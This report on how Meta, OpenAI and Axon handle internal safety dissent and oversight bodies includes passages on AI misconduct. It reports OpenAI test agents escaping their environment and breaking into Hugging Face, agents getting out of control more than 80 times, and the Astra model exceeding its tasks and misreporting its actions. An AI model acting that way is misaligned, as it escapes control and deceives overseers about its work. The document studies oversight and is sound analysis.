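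Teenagers can still use the Meta AI assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, and Meta has added parental controls to it. In July it introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with the assistant, according to Hutchinson's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026). Since October, parents who turn on supervision in the Meta AI app have been able to see the topics their teenager asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Meta had also previewed a control in October 2025 that would let parents turn off chats with its AI characters, nineteen months after staff had argued unsuccessfully for something very similar.

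### Too little authority, or poor judgement

The specialists may have lacked authority, or they may have had enough authority but missed the problem, either because they shared the company's assumptions or because they judged single examples instead of the product. In the formula from the first section, the first explanation means that a, the chance that the company acts on a warning, was low. The second means that d, the chance that a review detects the flaw, was low. These problems need different remedies. A veto for the child safety team might have secured parental controls in 2024, but it would not have stopped the standards if the people holding it had approved of them.

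The staff's lack of authority explains the outcome on parental controls well. They knew what they wanted, argued for it and lost, which would not surprise the practitioners whose interviews a later section describes. Clegg's case suggests that high rank was not enough either, since he was one of Meta's most senior executives and his doubts do not seem to have changed the plan.

It is much less convincing as an explanation of the standards, because nothing suggests that anyone who approved them objected. An objection from the chief ethicist would have been very useful to New Mexico's lawyers, so its absence from the messages Reuters reported is modest evidence that there wasn't one. But the approvers may also have kept quiet because they lacked the authority to change the outcome. If they approved the standards after the February 2024 meeting, they may have thought that Zuckerberg had settled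 the matter and that their job was to write down the details.

The format of the standards supports the idea that reviewers judged examples one at a time. Many of the rules paired an acceptable response with an unacceptable one. For the request "kids fighting", a chatbot could produce a picture of a boy punching a girl, but not a realistic one of a girl impaling another. A reviewer who compares two such examples decides where to draw a line, and may never ask whether the chatbot should be doing this kind of thing at all. Much of the risk of a companion chatbot comes from a teenager talking to the same character every night, which a reviewer can't see in any single reply. When Clegg asked what the products would be known for, he was asking about the whole product.

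There are also signs that staff shared assumptions. "Non-censorship" makes sense for a social network, which decides whether to remove what other people have written, but a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own product. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Reuters interviewed, drew the same distinction between letting users post troubling material and producing it. Staff who had spent years moderating posts might easily have applied the old principle to chatbots. The problem also went beyond children, since an exception to the ban on hate speech allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Because the document contained two such rules, an isolated mistake is a less likely explanation.

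Most likely, each explanation is right about a different group. The known dissenters worked on child safety and policy, and nobody has shown that the standards needed their approval. The approvers included an ethicist, but ethics and child protection are different kinds of expertise. A lawyer or engineer who saw the ethicist's name may also have checked that side of the document less carefully, which would resemble the moral licensing that sociologists suspected in banks.

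A specialist in the approval chain is therefore a different safeguard from a specialist who dissents. Approval is informative only if the approver sometimes refuses. In an invented example, 20% of proposed rules are harmful, and an approver passes every sound one. If the approver also passes 90% of the harmful rules, 18% of approved rules are harmful. If the approver passes only 30% of them, the share falls to 7%. A company could calculate its own figures from past decisions.

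### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the dated drafts of the standards, with the reviewers' comments. If the chief ethicist objected to the passages on children and was overruled, the ethicist lacked the authority to block them. If the reviewers discussed the passages and accepted them, they showed poor judgement. They may also have signed off on 200 pages without reading those passages, which would be closer to Meta's own explanation.

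Past refusals would also help show whether the approvers could block a policy. If an approver had refused to sign an earlier policy and Meta had changed it, the approvers had real power and chose not to use it here. If Meta had gone ahead anyway, the signature was a formality.

An experiment could separate the effect of shared assumptions from the effect of judging single examples, which neither record would do. Meta could randomly assign reviewers who had not seen the standards to two groups. One group would judge the original pairs of examples. The other would read a description of the companion product, including the ages of its users, and several weeks of simulated conversation between a character and a teenager. If the second group rejected romantic conversations with minors much more often, the format was probably the cause. If both groups accepted them, shared assumptions would be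 the more likely cause, and Meta would need reviewers from outside the company or from another profession. Half of each group should answer anonymously, because more objections from that half would suggest that some reviewers see the problem but are afraid to say so.

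## Safety executives and the board committee at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has a rule, at least on paper, that lets safety staff appeal over the head of its chief executive, Sam Altman. A committee of its nonprofit's board can halt a release even when he wants to go ahead. No known rule gave Meta's child safety staff a way to appeal over Mark Zuckerberg's head. Below the committee, OpenAI has changed several times who runs its safety work and whom they report to.

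### Superalignment and Preparedness

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team when it was about a year old, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark that also appears in TodayHeadline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion article by someone suing the company. He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. So his objection was about priorities and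 resources rather than a particular launch he had failed to stop. This suggests that promising a team resources does little good if the team cannot enforce the promise.

The Preparedness team worked closer to product launches. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, made the team responsible for reporting on dangerous capabilities, running safety drills and collecting proposed safeguards from other teams. It also created the Safety Advisory Group.

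In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning. Whatever the reason, the move shows that management can reassign an employee who runs safety tests. That makes the post less secure than a board seat, since a director can stay on after annoying the chief executive.

The advisory group has the same weakness, since the leadership appoints its members. Under the framework's 2025 version, the group can recommend a release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards, or it can ask for more tests. OpenAI asks it to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information, so employees can at least find out when the leadership overrules the group.

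### A committee of directors

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after the company disbanded Superalignment. The committee's first members were Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and it would make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Under the system OpenAI had described, the company's leadership made the final safety decisions and the board oversaw them, so Altman was now helping to oversee his own decisions.

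He left the committee later that year. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, also joined. The board set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI reported that the committee also reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, that autumn. By February 2025 OpenAI (2025) was telling governments that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

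### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's restructuring gave the committee a stronger legal basis. The company began as a nonprofit and wanted a for-profit business that could raise capital more easily. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

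The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. The committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' profits. Kolter cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

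This is a veto, and it covers more than the few catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that his committee's remit included a chatbot's effect on people's mental health.

If OpenAI needs the committee's approval for each release, a model has to wait until the members have had time to look at it, but if they only have the right to object, models can be released by default when the members are too busy to review them. The term "approval right" suggests the stricter arrangement, and Kolter has spoken of a "final review" before release. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, pointed out in September.

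### Whether the committee can use its power

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter, citing confidentiality, would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

He answered the question under oath in May 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This is evidence against Weissman's claim, because an approval process that sometimes delays a model has some effect. It would be stronger evidence if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed, for how long and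 why. A month's delay over a dangerous capability would count for more than a two-day wait for a missing test result. It is also unclear what would happen if the company refused a request, since it seems to have agreed each time.

The committee's main weakness is probably its lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have full-time staff overseeing the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode who signed that report, had been "cautiously optimistic" in November 2025, particularly if the committee could hire people. The foundation has since hired staff to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

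The foundation could insist on more, because the California agreement requires the company to provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. But when the coalition wrote its report, every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the same directors would be on both sides of a dispute over staff. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that OpenAI's website lists as customers.

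The agreement required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee in September, and he meets the requirement if he stays off the company's board. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He can read a safety report and see which test is missing, which matters more on a committee without staff. But he can't read everything, and his past at OpenAI may make him either better at judging what its staff tell him or more inclined to trust it.

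### Safety moves under research

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness, Madry's old post. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said they would work together on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro warned publicly of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time. He had Altman's support, but the framework's rules on release decisions don't mention a Head of Preparedness.

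Johannes Heidecke then left in July. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024, a job that included making models behave well and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that Mia Glaese would be the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

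The table describes the formal powers in the resulting arrangement, but an executive whom Altman trusts may have far more influence than the rules provide.

| Person or body | Answers to | Formal power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness (Scandinaro) | Not publicly clear | None in the framework's decision rules |
| Head of safety systems (Jain) | Glaese | None in the framework's decision rules |
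| Vice-president of research and safety (Glaese) | Probably Mark Chen | Decides only if Altman delegates the decision |
| Safety Advisory Group | Altman or his delegate | Recommends |
| Chief executive (Altman) | The company's board | Decides |
| Safety and Security Committee (Kolter) | The foundation's board | Can require safeguards or halt the release |

### Early influence against independence

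Mark Chen makes a good case that the change gives safety staff an earlier say. Researchers shape much of a model's behaviour in training, and a safety team that first sees the finished model can do little except add filters or ask for a delay. Someone who runs both research and safety can also change the training plan, or give safety researchers more computing power, without having to persuade another department. That might have helped with Leike's complaint.

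However, Superalignment also gives reason to doubt that working closely with the people who train the models is enough to secure chips for a safety project when a product needs them too. The team struggled for resources even though one of its leaders was OpenAI's chief scientist.

The argument for keeping safety independent of research is that if each has its own head, a serious dispute reaches Altman with someone arguing each side. If one person runs both, that person can settle the dispute, and Altman and the directors may hear only the result. Even a careful and honest person in Glaese's position will sometimes find the objections to a promising model less convincing than someone responsible only for safety would. The bank studies described earlier also weakly support independence.

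Much of this disagreement goes away if the company separates two kinds of safety work. The people who design safeguards, or train a model to be honest, gain a lot from working inside research. The people who judge whether the result is good enough gain less and risk more, because they are assessing their own manager's work. Heidecke's organisation did both jobs, and both moved under Glaese. OpenAI could keep the benefit Mark Chen described and avoid this conflict of interest by leaving the first group in research and having the second report to the committee.

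The committee relies on what the company tells it, which limits the independence OpenAI might say it already supplies. The reorganisation may also have put more managers between testers and the committee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each manager passes on 80% of the serious warnings they receive. The committee would hear 80% of warnings if there were one manager in between, but only 51% if there were three. If the committee had staff who found half of the warnings lost in the three-manager case, the share would rise to 76%. Directors therefore have a greater need for their own source of information when a company integrates its safety teams more closely into research.

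### The break-in and the August pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

Staff had earlier chances to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's account, on 27 June the people responding to suspicious activity linked it to an evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company made a repair and resumed the tests three days later. Heidecke announced his departure days before the attack. The early warnings came before the reorganisation, and nothing suggests that the reorganisation caused the attack.

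These decisions concerned an experiment inside the company, not a release, so the committee's veto over releases did not apply. People well below Altman probably made them, under pressure to get results. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have set rules for such tests. For example, it could have required work to stop after any escape until someone outside the team approved a restart. It is not public whether Kolter and his colleagues knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI gave them oversight of the investigation afterwards.

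In August a written threshold had more effect. OpenAI tested Astra, an upcoming model, and concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI took these steps before releasing Astra, with no public sign of a dispute.

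But the pause was narrower than the framework might suggest. For a model with Critical ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not written standards for those safeguards in advance. It could reply that it had only failed to rule the ability out, and that it took precautions before it was sure. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical, still without having updated the framework, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The coalition objects that OpenAI was inventing safeguards when it already needed them. That objection seems fair, and it shows a limit of this kind of rule, because the people who must apply the threshold can decide what counts as adequate.

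### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex.

Jain gave two reasons: the model did not stay well enough within the scope of what a user had authorised, and it did not communicate well enough about the work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in testing the model tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions. It was more deceptive than its predecessor by OpenAI's own measure. The two faults are worse together, because a user who can't trust the model's report can't easily tell when it has exceeded its task.

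The public record does not show who made the decision. Rai and TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* both attribute it to OpenAI, relying on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Jain explained the decision but did not claim to have made it. The framework gave the final decision to Altman or someone he had designated, so one of them most likely made it, though this inference rests only on normal procedure. The Safety and Security Committee could also have required the halt. Its proceedings are confidential, so its absence from the news coverage is weak evidence that it was not involved.

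It is also unclear from the subject of the complaint who made the decision. The decision may have come from outside the usual procedure, because deception and overstepping are not among the framework's three main risk categories. The Safety Advisory Group could well have considered them, though, because the framework also requires systems with high hacking ability to have safeguards against acting on their own. The committee can act on any safety concern, including these.

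The answer matters for the argument over the reorganisation. If Jain's team objected and Glaese took its side, Mark Chen can say that a safety team inside research won an important argument within three months. If the research side wanted to launch and the committee stopped it, the case supports independence. Altman may also have decided largely for his own reasons. Earlier that month, he had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, so releasing a model his staff described as more deceptive would have been awkward.

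Whoever made the decision made it late, after OpenAI had trained the model and planned its launch, and just before the company's developer conference. The case is decent evidence that safety findings can stop a release at OpenAI, but poor evidence that safety concerns influence products earlier in development. TechRadar expected a modified version fairly soon. If that's right, OpenAI gave up some time and revenue but not the product.

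A choice about how to build a model would be a better test of early influence. OpenAI and outside researchers check for misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI describes the ability to monitor its models as a core part of its research. According to press reports, some of its latest models use designs that make this reasoning harder to monitor. If that is right, the company accepted weaker safety monitoring at the design stage, when Mark Chen's arrangement should help most. Safety researchers may have won concessions that are not public.

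Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such choices. He also wanted independent oversight, so that outsiders would not have to rely entirely on a company's voluntary process. The Astra decision gave him little of either. Without revealing any trade secret, OpenAI could have published a short note on who recommended the halt, who approved it and whether anyone had wanted to launch.

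### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on safety and had recently publicly expressed alarm about AI or the company. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring chains of thought.

OpenAI first said that the dismissed researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to the newsletter thezvi, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the case involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" in its investigation, beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that it had never dismissed anyone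 for that.

The researchers disputed this in an open letter and in their own posts, which Financial Express summarised. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. According to the letter, Korbak believed he was following company policy when he talked to outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. They said Balesni had been trying to protect the monitoring of future models, with support from executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive at once.

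Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI has not described the additional breach, so they can't judge how serious it was, though employers often have legal reasons to say little about individuals. The researchers have given much more detail, but they chose which details to give. Thezvi, which is sceptical of OpenAI, reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but that reflects the company's reputation more than any evidence about these three people.

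Both sides may also be sincere. The letter describes an unprecedented investigation during which OpenAI was still writing its internal policies. A researcher can then see a conversation as part of the job while a manager sees it as a breach. The most useful evidence would be the written rules at the time and whether OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material the same way.

For safety oversight at OpenAI, how the dismissals affected colleagues matters almost as much as who is right about the dismissals. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts. A committee without its own staff needs employees who will bring it bad news, and Balesni had been in touch with board members. Even if the dismissals were fully justified, an employee who doesn't know why they happened may decide it is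 safer not to contact a director.

OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of safety staff in "a note from our research leaders". The note therefore came from the side of the organisation that safety staff now reported to. This doesn't show that the research leaders made the decision or made it badly. But an independent safety executive, or Kolter's committee, could have reviewed the evidence in confidence and said whether safety advocacy had played any part, and employees would have had more reason to believe the answer.

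The researchers' letter, addressed to the board and its safety committee among others, asked OpenAI to preserve the monitoring of its models, keep discussion with outside researchers open, set clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, and honour its promises to embed outside assessors, whose agreements a later section describes. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. This is weak evidence of its commitment, since the company could hardly have said it opposed open discussion. Publishing the rules on outside contact would be harder for OpenAI and would be stronger evidence.

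### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office had negotiated the agreement on the committee a year earlier. Bonta alleged that the company had misled the public about safety and had knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. He argued that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development above safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

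Bonta also referred to 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes it harder to treat the July break-in as a freak event, though the figure doesn't mean there were 80 attacks on other companies, and a company that counts its failures carefully will report more of them than one that doesn't look. It also raises the question of how many of these incidents the directors knew about.

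OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He told CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI would continue to work with Bonta's office. His point that other developers have the same problem somewhat weakens the charge of unusual recklessness, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control.

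The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state can win without proving that the safety committee failed. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order changing how OpenAI tests models could matter much more, because a judge could then enforce limits that managers had previously set for themselves.

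The defendants are the company and the foundation. This puts the committee in an uncomfortable position because the body it belongs to now has a legal interest in showing that OpenAI's safety practices were sound. A lawsuit may make directors more demanding, or more careful about putting criticism in writing. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes to trial, the state could ask for the committee's records from the weeks before the break-in and question Kolter about them. Musk's lawsuit similarly brought out the two delays that Kolter had earlier declined to discuss.

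## Axon's ethics board and police technology, 2018 to 2025

Axon's ethics board had less formal power than OpenAI's safety committee, since it couldn't delay or stop anything, but it saw products much earlier. Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses an electric current to make a person's muscles contract. About 94% of US police agencies issue it. Axon is also the country's largest producer of police body cameras and runs an online service where police store their footage and other evidence.

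Police departments buy Axon's products, but the people most likely to be hurt by them are those the police stop, search or film. That gives the company a particular reason to consult outsiders.

### What the board could see and publish

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise it on products that use AI, but not to approve them. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). They included Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, and Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI. Axon chose the first members and later added people they suggested. It paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

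In April 2018, about forty civil rights groups wrote to the new board, asking it to reject real-time face recognition on body cameras outright and to give the most weight to people from heavily policed communities. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon had invited declined to join, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, signed the letter, though one of its senior lawyers later joined the board.

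Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it, and to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how someone might misuse them. Members sent written questions to its engineers, and reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information. At first the company gave them too much information at once, and its presentations took up most of the meetings. In one case members learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon then began to send briefings in advance. It also asked the Policing Project, a centre that Friedman directs at his university, to staff the board, and paid it $20,000 towards the cost. Employees could take concerns to a designated board member without being named.

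Board members had to keep quiet about products still in development, but could discuss them freely once Axon made them public. If Axon abandoned a product, members still could not discuss it, so the public would normally never hear about an idea the board had talked Axon out of at an early stage.

### Face recognition in 2019

The board took up face recognition first, because some people were already discussing its use in body cameras. Axon said none of its staff were working on a product to match faces against a database. Its engineers were developing simpler software that finds faces in footage so that police can blur them before releasing the video.

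Members worked through three uses they expected to be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and recognising people on a short "most wanted" list. All three turned out to be complicated. For example, nobody knew how often police took drivers to the station just to identify them, so the benefit of doing it at the roadside was hard to estimate. Asking for the driver's consent would not help much, because many people don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

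The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It performed poorly in real conditions, with a moving camera and bad light, and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. Members also disliked claims about "accuracy", because a system can err in two ways, by matching the wrong person or by missing the right one.

A single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, five of them are on a watch list, and the system is right about each person 99.9% of the time. It will probably find all five, but it will also flag about ten others, so about two in three matches will be wrong. An officer who trusts a wrong match may approach an innocent person and expect that person to be violent.

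Besides better software, the board wanted evidence of a real benefit, limits that police could not remove from the product, and a public, democratic decision before any city or state adopted it. The board left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical, and planned to return to the question.

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed not to sell face matching on body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. This became the board's best-known success. It mattered because of Axon's market share, but the company gave up little, since it wasn't building the product. The commitment was also much weaker than the ban the civil rights groups had asked for.

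### The products that Axon changed

The board's effect on a finished feature is better evidence of its influence. In 2020 Axon developed a tool that let the public capture social media posts and web pages and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos, excessive policing and the safety of people who used the tool to report police misconduct. Axon disconnected the tool from Axon Citizen, its service for collecting evidence from the public, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

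That year Axon also agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars and its first product to read licence plates automatically. The board had urged the company to treat the communities that police serve as its real customers. Axon responded by hiring Regina Holloway, who had worked at the Policing Project, as its first vice-president of community impact.

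These accounts come from the board and its staff, who had some interest in showing that their work was worthwhile. They are specific enough to be credible, but they don't show how often Axon ignored the board's advice. The members who later resigned said that it had done so "on some prior occasions", without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Axon accepted most of the board's recommendations or only a minority, which makes it hard to judge how much influence the board had.

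### A year of work on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser works at up to 25 feet, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save some of the more than 1,000 people US police shoot dead each year. The board spent more than a year on the proposal (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023, *Axon's Project ION*).

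Some members thought uses such as crowd control and border patrols were too objectionable to consider. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was replacing a gun with a drone when approaching an armed person would endanger an officer. It then designed a small pilot with all the safeguards it could think of, so that members would vote on the best version of the idea. A human would make every decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Local lawmakers would have to approve the drones, and Axon could disable them if a police agency misused them.

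Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence. Only three studies provided much evidence about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. After Chicago police received Tasers, their use of force rose by 10% and their use of guns did not fall. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers, though more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Taser training first. Officers in Las Vegas used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

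The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The four supporters thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, given how many lives the drone might save. The majority agreed that it might save lives but doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. If the pilot succeeded, Axon might sell the drone to agencies much less careful than the one that tested it.

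The board's judgement was more about American policing than the device, so Axon's engineers couldn't have addressed it with a better design. In effect, the board was advising Axon to give up the product until other institutions improved, which could take decades.

Sources differ on the board's size. A press release issued with the resignations put it at 13 members, but the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives the vote as 8–4, which makes 12, and Friedman and colleagues also count 12. The statement puts the vote "only a few weeks" before Axon's announcement of 2 June 2022. Friedman and colleagues narrow this to less than three weeks, so the vote took place in mid-May.

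### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would develop Taser drones and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly asked Axon not to go ahead.

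Smith announced the plan on Thursday 2 June. Axon would station drones in schools and other buildings and link them to camera networks so that a remote operator could stop a gunman within 60 seconds. Board members had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated this use or proposed safeguards for it. They had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the plan required. There were also practical objections, since gunmen often wear body armour and barricade themselves in classrooms.

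Axon (2022) disclosed near the end of a long press release that most of the board had voted against the earlier proposal. It also said it had asked the board to consider giving further advice. Later that day, the company published the board's statement condemning the plan.

By Sunday, nine members had decided to leave. Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer on the board, told Reuters about the resignations, and Smith then announced that Axon was pausing the project, according to UAS Vision. The nine published their statement the next day.

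At least one of the members who resigned had supported the pilot. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, told The Record in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that she had voted for it but that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not thought through. Members who disagreed about the drone could agree that Axon should have consulted them about putting it in schools, so the resignations were not simply a protest by the majority whose vote Smith had ignored.

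### Smith's reply

Smith said he had gone public because he agreed there were many questions to answer and wanted more people to help answer them. He described crying with his wife and children after the news from Uvalde, and said he was "done waiting for politicians". In an online question session, he denied trying to profit from the tragedy, saying there were easier ways to make money. Danielle Citron, a law professor who resigned from the board, believed he sincerely wanted fewer people to die from gunfire.

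He also explained why the board could not overrule the company. Axon had filled it with people sceptical of the police because its own staff made tools for the police. If the board had that power, he argued, Axon would have to add more members sympathetic to law enforcement and would lose the criticism it wanted. He pointed out that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone.

This is a good argument against giving a board of critics a veto, but it doesn't explain why the board had only two days to comment. A right to delay an announcement by, say, sixty days would have left the decision with Smith and given the board time to consider the use in schools.

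Smith's claim that the announcement was meant to start a conversation is less convincing. After the resignations he called the drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), and said the delivery date had only expressed what might be possible. But Axon had stated in its press release that formal development had begun, with a working prototype due in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Smith did concede that his passion for the idea had led Axon to move quickly.

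Axon had promised to consult the board before a launch and to give it an opportunity to discuss risky technology while the company was still considering it. Axon might also say that it kept the first part of that promise because it hadn't launched anything, but Friedman and colleagues call the announcement a breach.

### What the resignations achieved

Smith announced a much larger plan despite the board's vote against a small pilot, but Axon paused the plan within three days. The departure of board members probably contributed a lot to the pause, though the company also faced other pressure. EFF had urged people to challenge Smith at his question session, and it credited both public criticism and the board.

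Resignation gives outside advisers influence because they lose fairly little by resigning. A member who attended both meetings gave up $15,000 a year but kept a main job elsewhere, whereas an employee who resigns gives up a salary. The members' reputations had also given Axon credibility, which they could publicly withdraw. Their confidentiality agreements no longer stopped them from discussing the drone, because Axon had announced it. In January 2023 they published their reasons for opposing the pilot, along with the safeguards they had designed.

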